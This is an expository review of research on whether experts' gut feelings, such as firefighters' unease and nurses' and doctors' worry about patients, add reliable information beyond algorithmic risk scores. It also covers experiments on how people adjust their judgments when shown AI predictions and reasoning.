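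Retellings tend to make the story more mysterious. In a similar story on FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, the officer may not have reacted to anything specific. But Captain L told the interviewers, "The quietness got me." He could say what was odd, though not what it meant. We can't know whether he could have named the quietness while he was in the room, or only after ten years of thinking about it.

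Even the 1988 report gives two versions of the collapse. In one, the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew leaving. In the other, the captain was still inside, asking about a man he thought was missing, and escaped through a window. Cases like his were also rare, with a mismatch making an officer rethink at only three of the study's 156 decision points. The study therefore has far more evidence about fast recognition than about unease.

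### Neonatal nurses and early infection

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used similar interviews in a 1993 study of nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some of the nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses at first couldn't explain how. When the interviewers asked about particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some of these cues hadn't yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and based a training programme on them.

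*The Power of Intuition* (Klein, 2004) describes one of these cases, with the names changed. Darlene, who had six years' experience in neonatal intensive care, walked past a premature baby, Melissa, and thought she "just looked funny". Melissa's nurse, Linda, was experienced but new to this kind of ward. Linda had noticed nearly every sign and found a harmless explanation for each.

| Sign | How Linda understood it | What Darlene made of it |
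|---|---|---|
| Temperature falling but still normal | The baby needed a warmer incubator | A possible sign of infection |
| Heel still bleeding after a blood sample | Perhaps a clumsy needle prick | A danger sign |
| Sleepiness | Babies sleep a lot | Lethargy |
| Blotchy skin with an olive tinge | Newborns change colour | A possible sign of infection |
| Rounded belly | Digestion still maturing | Food staying in the stomach |

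Darlene examined the baby, read the chart and questioned Linda. Then she called the doctor, who ordered antibiotics and a blood culture. The culture confirmed an infection 24 hours later. Klein writes that treatment would probably have come too late if they had waited for that result.

A brief pause to examine the patient turned a vague feeling into a list of symptoms, and the doctor acted on the list. The case shows that a model might detect some causes of an expert's unease but not others. The falling temperature was in the chart, where software that follows trends could have found it, but only someone who had seen the patient would have known about the skin colour and the bleeding heel.

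Even with an interviewer's help, an expert may not find the true reasons for their unease. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that a skill becomes automatic with practice, so experts lose track of its steps and often describe it incompletely or wrongly. The cues experts report in interviews are therefore hypotheses that someone still has to check against outcomes.

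Giving experts a list of cues can make their judgments worse. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, an accurate written list of the visible features, or the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first helped trainee doctors, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking. An experienced nurse who feels uneasy may therefore do better to look at the patient again before reading a checklist.

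### False alarms and missed cases

These interviews can't supply a likelihood ratio. Klein and colleagues asked officers for challenging or unusual incidents. A captain who had once ordered everyone out of a house because of a bad feeling had little reason to mention it if the floor then held. He also wouldn't know about every fire where he should have felt uneasy and didn't.

Suppose a neonatal unit treats 1,000 infants, 60 of whom develop an infection, and one nurse feels uneasy about 30% of the infants who develop one and 30% of those who don't. She will have been right about 18 infected infants before their tests came back, and each case will make a convincing story. She will also have been uneasy about 282 infants who were fine. Because she is equally likely to feel uneasy about either group, her likelihood ratio is 1 and her unease is no evidence of infection. An interviewer who asked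 only about infections she had caught would not discover this.

False alarms are a risk in neonatal intensive care. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses recognise a dangerous bowel disease in newborns and found that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during an infant's stay. Experienced nurses therefore follow the signs over time and watch for clusters. This should reduce false alarms, but we would need to count them to know by how much.

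Another weakness is how the experts were chosen. The fire study relied on rank and years of service, and some departments chose which officers the researchers could interview. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in this field most often identify experts by asking their colleagues. Larrick and Feiler object that an astrologer can have a good reputation and reason eloquently without predicting anything, and they count people as experts only if they repeatedly perform better than others. The fire study couldn't apply that standard because the researchers studied how the officers decided, not whether they were right. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

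### The two validity conditions

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough that objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with what happens next or with the results of possible actions. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. When both conditions are met, they expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually.

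An environment can be regular without being certain. Skilled poker players find more good bets than other players do, even though many of those bets lose. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein consider long-range political events and the future prices of individual stocks practically unpredictable. Philip Tetlock followed political experts for years and found their long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

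In other settings the cues exist but people have had no chance to learn them. One fire in the 1988 study burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station. The local crews had never faced anything like it. They often deliberated in groups, sometimes for hours, instead of recognising what to do, and eventually called in consultants.

Neonatal intensive care comes close to meeting both conditions. Infections usually cause early signs, and a blood culture shows within a day whether the baby is infected. The doctor ordered a culture along with the antibiotics, so Darlene found out that she had been right even though treatment had already begun.

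Feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, calls environments where this happens "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A hospital that calculated his likelihood ratio would have trusted him more every year. A record of successful hunches is only good evidence if acting on the hunch doesn't cause the outcome.

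Expertise also varies within one job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. James Shanteau's 1992 review listed professions where experts perform well and those where they perform poorly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Similarly, a nurse whose unease about infection is reliable may have no special skill at sensing which patients will struggle at home, so a hospital should judge the nurse's record separately for each kind of problem.

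### Where algorithms do best

Kahneman and Klein describe two situations in which algorithms significantly outperform people. In the first, the cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much inconsistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained only the clinicians' own habits, so their advantage must have come from applying those habits the same way every time.

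In the second situation, the environment is so predictable that an algorithm rarely fails, as with automatic trains at airports, while people make mistakes when their attention lapses. Between these extremes, experts can do well because people usually discover strong, simple cues if they get enough practice and feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that studies in Meehl's tradition had found no clear case of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that an algorithm used.

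That is less reassuring now than in 2009, when they were mostly discussing formulas with a few variables. Current AI models can learn subtle patterns from images, such as the portraits in Kim and colleagues' test. An expert's advantage over such a model has to come mainly from information the model lacks or from a case unlike those it learned from.

According to Kahneman and Klein, designers of a good algorithm need the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the expense, and little risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. An expert who feels that a patient is unlike any she has seen may have found a case for which the model has the wrong variables or no similar cases.

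### Strong feelings and accurate ones

Experts are better at noticing anomalies in a situation than at judging their own intuitions. When they notice an anomaly, Kahneman and Klein write, they are "detecting violations of patterns in the external situation". But good and bad intuitions feel the same, and even experts have little skill at telling them apart.

In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how well each one would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the evidence is, so several weak, redundant signs can make a person very sure. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only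 about 70% of the time.

The strength of an expert's unease is a poor guide to how much it should count. A doctor will usually learn more by asking an uneasy nurse what looks different from normal than by asking how sure she is. However, the evidence that experts are good at detecting anomalies is weaker than the experimental evidence against trusting their confidence. Kahneman and Klein support the claim about anomalies mainly with descriptions of how doctors think, which include no count of false alarms.

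### Doubts about the two conditions

It is hard to tell in advance whether an environment is regular enough. Kahneman and Klein admit that the result of Tetlock's study wasn't obvious when he began it, and the experts' failure was part of their evidence that long-range politics is unpredictable. If researchers can tell that a field is regular only by checking whether its experts succeed, the regularity condition adds little to the experts' track record. The condition is more useful where there is other evidence of regularity, such as medical knowledge that infections cause early symptoms.

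Meeting the conditions may not be enough to make an expert's intuition reliable. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that baseball scouts, who see huge numbers of players, gave too much weight to how a player looked. Larrick and Feiler add that people stop improving when their practice stops challenging them, so 10,000 hours of easy cases won't prepare a doctor for hard ones. Years of experience are therefore weak evidence that someone's unease is reliable.

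Klein has also defended hunches where his own conditions for trusting intuition seem to fail. In 2011 he discussed child protection workers, who judge whether a child is safe at home. Pay is low, many leave, and by his account they don't develop expertise. Yet he worried that checklists would crowd out a caseworker's sense of menace in the way parents behave. Under his conditions, that feeling would count for little as a prediction of abuse and would be a poor reason to take a child away. It could still justify a pause, such as a second visit.

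## Clinical studies that recorded unease and checked it against outcomes

To count how often hunches are wrong, which interviews can't do, researchers need a record of whether the expert felt uneasy about each case, made before the outcome was known. Most studies of this kind come from medicine. A doctor or nurse ticks a box or picks a score for each patient, and researchers later look up who became seriously ill.

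The results are usually two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients whom the clinician flagged, and specificity is the share of other patients whom the clinician didn't flag. Dividing the sensitivity by one minus the specificity gives the likelihood ratio. A hospital also needs to know how many false alarms to expect for each case caught, which depends on both the ratio and how common the illness is.

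### Gut feelings about children who don't seem seriously ill

In 2004, family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium, assessed 3,890 children with a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, they recorded their clinical impression, meaning whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness. They separately recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) compared these judgments with hospital records.

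The doctors' clinical impression was reassuring for 3,369 of the children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt uneasy about 46 of these 3,369 children, including two of the six. Their unease therefore had a sensitivity of 33.3%, a specificity of 98.7% and a likelihood ratio of 25.5, with 22 false alarms for each infection caught. This resembles a nurse disagreeing with her ward's software, except that the reassuring assessment was the doctor's own.

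Suppose a model gives a risk of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Unease with a likelihood ratio of 25.5 raises the odds to 25.5 to 49, a risk of about 34%. On the invented surgical ward, where a pause is worthwhile above 5% and a reversal above 50%, a 34% risk would justify a pause but not a reversal.

However, the ratio rests on only two children. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.0, which puts the new risk anywhere from 14% to 63%. That whole range supports a pause, but only the top of it supports a reversal. The ratio may also differ for patients with a 2% risk, since the Belgian children's risk was about 0.2%. Their risk was 4.4% when unease was recorded, slightly too low for a pause on the invented ward, though the danger of missing a case of meningitis might justify a lower threshold.

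Apart from a few rare signs such as convulsions, the strongest influence on the doctors' gut feelings was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. A child who didn't laugh also made doctors uneasy, but a high temperature made no difference. A model given only measurements would lack the parent's comparison, which the doctor has, but a receptionist could ask every parent the same question and enter the answer. All the features on the form together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so much of what the doctors were reacting to remains unknown.

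Across all 3,890 children, the doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of the 21 with serious infections and raised 107 false alarms, or about eight for each infection flagged. These figures make unease look even more useful, but 11 of the 13 were children whom the doctor had also judged seriously ill, or whose forms lacked a clinical impression. Most of the correct gut feelings may therefore have added nothing to the doctor's clinical judgment.

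Doctors sent nine of the 21 infected children home or kept treating them without a referral, despite having a gut feeling that something was wrong with four of them. One was a one-year-old with pneumonia whose doctor had diagnosed an asthma attack. Van den Bruel and colleagues proposed that a gut feeling should always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents on what to watch for. They didn't propose sending every such child to hospital, because they expected this to cause many unnecessary emergency visits if inexperienced clinicians did it.

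### Weaker results in England and Latvia

A larger English study found much less value in gut feelings. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) analysed records from 518 family doctors and nurse practitioners who had seen 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. At the end of each child's form, the clinician answered yes or no to "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". They said yes for 1,706 children, or 20%, compared with about 3% in Belgium.

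Within 30 days, 78 children were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection, and clinicians had flagged 30 of them. Their flags had a sensitivity of 38%, a specificity of 80% and a likelihood ratio of 1.9, with 56 false alarms for each admission correctly flagged. Unease with that ratio would raise a 2% risk to only 3.7%, too little to justify a pause on the hypothetical ward.

Even this small effect largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for signs the clinicians had recorded. The odds of admission were 2.47 times as high for flagged children before the adjustment, and 1.11 times as high (interval 0.65 to 1.89) after adjusting for wheezing, laboured breathing, vomiting, age and a few other factors. Adding the gut feeling to a formula that already used those signs would have improved it little or not at all.

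The clinicians were probably reporting worries they could have explained. They heard crackles in the lungs of 53% of the flagged children and 10% of the others. A formula using the recorded signs and the clinician's years of experience could pick out the flagged child from a pair of one flagged and one unflagged child 82% of the time. Turnbull and colleagues also think that many clinicians interpreted the question broadly, as asking whether the child had a significant illness.

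That can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried a definition closer to the Belgian one, using the 242 children whom the clinician had flagged but scored as only mildly ill. The odds of admission for this group were 1.26 times as high, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13. The top of that interval is well below the bottom of the Belgian interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

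The two studies also counted different outcomes. The Belgian study counted serious infections that kept a child in hospital for at least 24 hours and that a panel confirmed from evidence such as X-rays and cultures. The English study counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and wheezing, and a quarter of the admissions came 12 days or more after the visit. A doctor who senses that a child is ill today may be unable to foresee an admission two weeks later. When Turnbull and colleagues counted only admissions within a week, flagged children had 4.2 times the odds of admission before adjustment and 1.62 times after it, though the confidence interval still included no effect.

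A bias in the Belgian study may have worked in the opposite direction. The doctors referred more of the children who made them uneasy, so those children had more tests, which gave hospitals more chances to find an infection. The researchers reply that the ratio was about as high among children who gave a reassuring clinical impression, and doctors didn't usually refer those children at once.

A third study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), enrolled 162 children with fever at a children's emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. The doctors recorded their gut feelings after the first examination, before seeing test results. They flagged 23 of the 46 children with a serious infection and 19 of the 116 without one, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The interval for that ratio, 1.9 to 5.1, lies entirely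 above 1, although the abstract says that gut feeling was "not significantly predictive". The doctors' unease was modest evidence of serious infection, too weak to confirm one.

| Study group | Had the outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | False alarms per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, children with a reassuring clinical impression | 0.2% | 33% | 98.7% | 25.5 | 22 |
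| Belgium, all children | 0.5% | 62% | 97.2% | 22.4 | 8 |
| England, children with coughs | 0.9% | 38% | 80% | 1.9 | 56 |
| Latvia, children with fever | 28% | 50% | 84% | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The doctors in Riga had fewer than one false alarm per case, while the Belgian doctors had 22 among the children who seemed less ill. Yet the Belgian ratio is eight times as high. The Belgian doctors had more false alarms per case because serious infection was about 160 times as common among the children in Riga. A hospital that judges its staff by false alarms alone will therefore undervalue those who look for rare problems.

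In Riga, the doctors' unease probably added little to the signs they had already recorded. They had noted at least one standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or rapid breathing, in 21 of the 23 infected children they flagged. Parents' concern was also much less informative there than the Belgian results might suggest. Parents of about two-thirds of the children said the illness was different from earlier ones, and the likelihood ratio of their concern was only 1.4. Most parents who take a feverish child to an emergency department are probably already worried.

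Feeling reassured was more informative. The Riga doctors could also record an intuitive feeling that the illness would pass by itself, and two of the 46 children they recorded it for had a serious infection. Doctors had this feeling 8.8 times as often about children without a serious infection as about children with one, though the confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 34.8. Having no gut feeling of danger meant much less, since 19% of the children in that group had a serious infection. If a form records only worry, its readers can't tell a doctor who feels sure that a child is fine from one who has no feeling either way.

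More experienced doctors' gut feelings were not clearly more accurate. In Belgium, the odds of a gut feeling fell by 5% with each year since the doctor qualified, and senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors gradually learn to include the same cues in their conscious assessment. In England, by contrast, clinicians with more experience reported gut feelings more often. In Riga, certified paediatricians had a ratio of 4.9 and trainees 2.4, but the intervals overlap. The trainees caught 14 of 23 infections and raised 14 false alarms, while the certified paediatricians caught nine of 23 and raised five. The senior doctors may simply have been less ready to report a gut feeling.

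### Nurses' worry on adult wards

Nurses on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota gave each patient a score called the Worry Factor at the start of a shift, and again if their worry changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse didn't think the patient was deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, analysed 31,159 patient-shifts. There were 169 emergencies: 76 transfers to intensive care, 86 calls to a rapid response team (which treats patients who suddenly get worse) and seven calls for resuscitation.

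On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. After a worry score of 3 or 4, the chance of a transfer within 24 hours was 2.6% (likelihood ratio 17.8), or about 37 false alarms per transfer. After a score of 4, it was 5.8% (likelihood ratio 40.4), or about 16 false alarms per transfer. (The paper's discussion gives the ratio of 40.4 for scores of 3 or more, but the results give it only for 4.) When 24-hour periods were ranked by worry score, one that ended in a transfer ranked above one that didn't about 92% of the time.

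These ratios may not measure unease. A nurse can give a 4 to a patient who is gasping for air and explain why. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't separate intuition from conscious analysis. They suggest intuition played some part, because worry predicted transfers better than most published scores based on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. But those scores came from other studies with other patients. To find out what worry adds, researchers would need to compare patients whose vital signs were equally reassuring, as the Belgian study did with clinical impressions.

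The nurses' worry could also help cause the outcome it was supposed to predict. When their worry rose to 2 or more, they called a doctor or other senior clinician over 90% of the time. After a score of 4, the chance of a rapid response call within a day was 63%. The worried nurse may have made that call herself, so the call is poor evidence that she was right. Transfers to intensive care are better evidence, but the clinicians who decided on them had often heard from the nurse first.

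Three reviewers per case also examined 492 possible deteriorations that the nurses had identified. Without knowing the worry score, they judged whether the patient had been getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. At least two of the three agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77%. By this standard there were only 0.3 false alarms per correct one, because it also counted patients who got significantly worse but never needed intensive care. The reviewers confirmed 79% of the alarms from nurses with at least a year's experience and 68% of those from newer nurses. They didn't search for cases that all the nurses had missed, so their reviews can't be used to calculate sensitivity.

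In 611 patient-shifts, the bedside nurse and the nurse in charge scored the same patient, and they agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses gave about 98% of patients a 0 or 1 at the start of a shift, and two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree about 95% of the time. The doubly scored patients may have included more difficult cases, but the agreement rate alone is little evidence of whether both nurses would notice the same rare problem.

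### Scales that break worry into signs

Another approach is to ask what nurses notice when they worry. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of adult wards. They collected 170 descriptions, reduced them to 37 signs and symptoms, and sorted these into ten groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, inability to finish a sentence |
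| Circulation | Clammy skin, change in colour |
| Temperature | Shivering, fever |
| Mental state | Confusion, lethargy |
| Agitation | Restlessness, anxiety |
| Pain | New or increasing pain |
| Unexpected course | No progress, swollen abdomen |
| Patient's own feeling | Feeling unwell, a sense of impending doom |
| Nurse's observation | Change in behaviour, a look in the eyes |
| Knowing without a rationale | Gut feeling, knowing that something is wrong |

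Only the last group clearly meets the definition of unease. It appeared in 11 of the 18 studies, but all 11 relied on what nurses said about their work. In the five studies that analysed records of rapid response calls citing worry, the reasons were concrete, such as breathlessness, confusion or pain. Nurses may have found a reason by the time they called, or may have thought a gut feeling wouldn't be taken seriously enough to write down. Either way, call records are a poor source of evidence about unexplained unease.

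Seven of the 18 studies reported that nurses sometimes worried before vital signs got worse. If that is common, unease could give an earlier warning than software that relies on those signs. But most of the evidence was retrospective, as Douw and colleagues note, so like the interviews with firefighters, it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Douw's team turned the groups into a scoring tool, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) report in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* that it predicted unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care well. Its nine indicators match the first nine groups in the review, but it leaves out knowing without a rationale. Its success is therefore evidence for the signs behind worry, not for unease that a nurse can't explain.

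The Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale, published in 2023, scores what a nurse notices about a patient on nine items, including facial expression, skin colour, responsiveness and gaze. The nurse rates each item 0 (not present), 1 (present) or 2 (very present), and a total of 5 or more out of 18 means high risk. Haegdorens, Wils and Franck, who developed the scale, reported that it outperformed the National Early Warning Score, a British tool based on vital signs.

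In a commentary, Zhao and colleagues criticise the scale for giving no clear boundary between "present" and "very present", so two nurses could give the same patient different totals. Changes in skin colour are also harder to see on dark skin. The developers had tested the scale in only one hospital and against only one other tool. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the scale with vital signs.

The objective definitions they call for would make the scale more consistent but move it further from intuition. A nurse who can rate a patient's gaze as 2 has already put part of her feeling into words. That rating is useful, but the scale leaves out the nurse who finds nothing to rate and still thinks the patient looks wrong. A tenth item that simply recorded whether she was worried would let researchers check whether her feeling adds anything to the other nine.

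### Worry compared with a risk score

Three recent studies compared staff judgment with a computed risk for hospital patients and examined whether combining the two improved the prediction. None recorded unexplained unease directly.

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple forecast. Nurses in six New York emergency departments answered yes or no to whether each arriving patient would be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, their answers had a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 85.7%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 and roughly one false alarm per correct prediction of admission. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a machine-learning model. Adding the nurses' answers to the model lowered its accuracy slightly, to 86.2%.

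The result is weaker evidence against nurses' judgment than it appears. The model's inputs included the nurses' triage notes and the severity grade given at triage, so its predictions already drew on much of their judgment. The method of combining predictions was also crude, because it predicted admission only when more than half of the votes favoured it. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, as the description implies, both had to predict admission. A nurse could then overturn the model's prediction that a patient would be admitted, but not its prediction that a patient would go home.

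Nover and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues that came closer to the test Meehl proposed. Overall, nurses predicted admissions less accurately than a scoring tool, but they outperformed it when they were very confident. Cameron's team suggested using the tool unless the nurse was certain it was wrong. The finding supports listening to a nurse's confident forecast, which may differ from a vague feeling that something is wrong.

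The other two studies measured concern indirectly, through what staff did. A worried nurse may check a patient more often, so the number of chart entries can serve as a measure of her worry. The CONCERN warning system uses the same idea. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records from 63,285 intensive care patients in the United States to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. It compared the frequency of charting with a simple score based on vital signs and level of consciousness.

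| Information used | Sensitivity | Alarms that were correct | False alarms per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple clinical score | 24% | 12% | 7.3 |
| Frequency of charting | 23% | 19% | 4.3 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 2.8 |

Charting frequency clearly added information to the score. But doctors may order more frequent checks for patients they already know to be very ill, so the extra information could come from the doctors' explicit judgment as well as from a nurse's worry. The score was also basic, and a stronger model might have extracted more information from the same vital signs.

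Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, used a stronger comparison. They trained a model on the pager messages that staff at a Tennessee hospital sent each other about patients, covering 111,346 hospital stays. They compared it with the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into widely used medical records software. They removed messages sent in the three hours before each emergency to avoid giving the model messages that simply announced it.

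For emergencies within the next 12 hours, the message model ranked a patient who would deteriorate above one who wouldn't 72% of the time. The index did so 77% of the time and the combination 80%. The message model's scores and the index's correlated at only about 0.3, which suggests that the messages contained information the index lacked. At the chosen alarm thresholds, the index raised 27 false alarms for each correct one, and the combination raised about nine. The false-alarm figures aren't fully comparable, because the combination made predictions only when a new message arrived, while the index updated every 15 minutes.

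The messages included ordinary clinical facts as well as worry, so the improvement can't be credited to intuition alone. They also left out any concerns that staff didn't send, and in 54% of the emergencies, staff had sent no new message in the previous six hours. The messages gave the Tennessee deterioration index new information, whereas the New York model already used the nurses' notes. This may explain why adding staff judgment helped only in Tennessee.

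### When acting on worry prevents the harm

All these measurements are harder to interpret if clinicians act on their worry. In the English study, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they flagged and 26% of the others. If the drugs kept some flagged children out of hospital, the gut feelings would look less accurate than they were. Turnbull and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because two other studies found that antibiotics didn't reduce hospital admissions for such infections.

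The problem is more serious on hospital wards, where a call for help can bring immediate treatment. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,634 rapid response calls at a hospital in São Paulo. When a nurse's worry was the only reason for the call, 40% of the patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when the only reason was abnormal vital signs.

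The worried nurses may have called about patients who were less ill. The researchers think instead that nurses called earlier and the team treated some patients before they needed intensive care, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish this. The patients in the worry-only group weren't obviously well, since 77% received medication after the call, about the same as the 75% in the vital-signs group. The study included only patients for whom somebody called, so it can't show how many patients nurses failed to worry about.

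Successful treatment can make a nurse's unease look much less accurate than it is. The invented nurse with a likelihood ratio of 6 is uneasy about six of the 20 patients who will deteriorate without a pause and 49 of the 980 who won't. If her pauses save four of the six, the hospital will record 16 deteriorations, only two of which she flagged. It will also record 53 false alarms among the 984 patients who stayed well, including the four her pauses saved. Her ratio will appear to be 2.3, below the 2.6 that justifies a pause on her ward, and a hospital that relied on that figure would stop pausing for her.

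The reviewers at the Mayo Clinic partly avoided this problem by judging whether the patient had been getting worse at the time of the alarm, so they could count an alarm as correct even if treatment then prevented an emergency. But they had access to the full medical record, including the staff's response, and knowing that a doctor had rushed to the bedside may have made the nurse's worry look more justified.

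## Experiments in which people and AI models disagree

Most of the clinicians in those studies recorded their worry without seeing a computed risk. A nurse who has just read a score of 2% may talk herself out of a worry that was right. Researchers can test this by asking people for a judgment, showing them an AI's answer and seeing whether they change their minds.

Most participants in these experiments are members of the public paid small amounts to take part online. The information they have and the AI lacks is usually a plain fact on the screen, closer to Meehl's broken leg than to a nurse's unease. People can defend a fact more easily than a feeling, so if a model's answer leads them to neglect facts, it would probably lead them to neglect feelings even more. Hardly anyone has tested this directly.

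### Averaging instead of adjusting

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. The researchers suspected that people take a weighted average,

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

and use the same w every time, whether or not they know something useful. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

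Suppose an algorithm predicts that a café will sell 100 sandwiches, but the manager knows about a street festival that will add 40. She should predict 140. If she averages her own forecast with the algorithm's, she'll predict 120. The next day she has no extra information and her own guess is 110, so she averages again and predicts 105, although the algorithm's 100 is the better forecast. She relies on the algorithm too much on the day of the festival and too little on the ordinary day.

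The participants did tend towards this habit, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. A third experiment trained people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, which cut the error by 34%.

The third remedy amounts to multiplying the model's odds by the likelihood ratio of unease, which can give a very different result from averaging. In the invented hospital, 4% of all patients deteriorate. If a nurse is worried, her worry has a likelihood ratio of 6, and she goes only by how the patient looks, she would put the risk at 20%. If the software also gives 20%, averaging the two gives 20%. But if the patient's look is independent of what the software reads, the risk is 60%, high enough to reverse the decision.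 Averaging treats her worry as a second opinion on the same evidence, so it can never raise the risk above the higher of the two figures.

Both remedies require people to know which of their information the algorithm lacks. The café manager knows about the festival, but a nurse who can't say what caused her unease can't check it against a list of the software's inputs. She may be reacting to a fast pulse that the software has already taken into account.

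### When the AI shows its reasoning

The clearest experiment on private information is a simulated hiring task in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025). In it, 752 people online predicted which job candidates a company would hire. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the right answer came from a formula that gave personality fit the most weight. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the personality rating. For the next 20, only the participants had it, and the researchers told them so.

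Participants decided on every candidate before they saw the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision, and earned money for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation. The other two also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning appear on the screen word by word.

| Reasoning shown | Final decisions that agreed with the AI, no private information | The same, with private information | Gain in accuracy from private information |
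|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used the personality rating and disagreed with the AI more once they had it. But those who read the AI's reasoning disagreed less often and gained less. The reasoning couldn't have covered personality fit, because the AI didn't have that rating, yet reading it still made people more willing to follow the recommendation. The short version of the reasoning had about the same effect as the long one.

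"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for this result, since even the group that read the long version kept about five-sixths of the gain. Some of the shortfall may also be because the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, which left less to gain in the second. But these participants had the strongest of the three cues as a number and knew for certain that the AI lacked it, while a nurse with a vague worry has neither advantage. Chen, Gao and Liang think real experts could be more resistant, because they trust their own knowledge, or less so, if the AI's reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field.

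### How an AI's confidence changes a person's own

An AI's displayed confidence can also change how sure people feel about their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people in the United States 120 descriptions of workers and asked whether each worker earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and said each time how confident they were. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%, while the participants were right on 64%.

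The gap between a participant's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI joined in, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start after the AI had gone. It didn't matter whether the AI advised the participants, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, and in that group the gap in the last stage was not clearly different from the gap in the first.

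This drift made most people more overconfident, because while they worked with the AI, 201 of the 270 were less confident than it was but already more confident than their accuracy justified. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship almost disappeared in the later stages.

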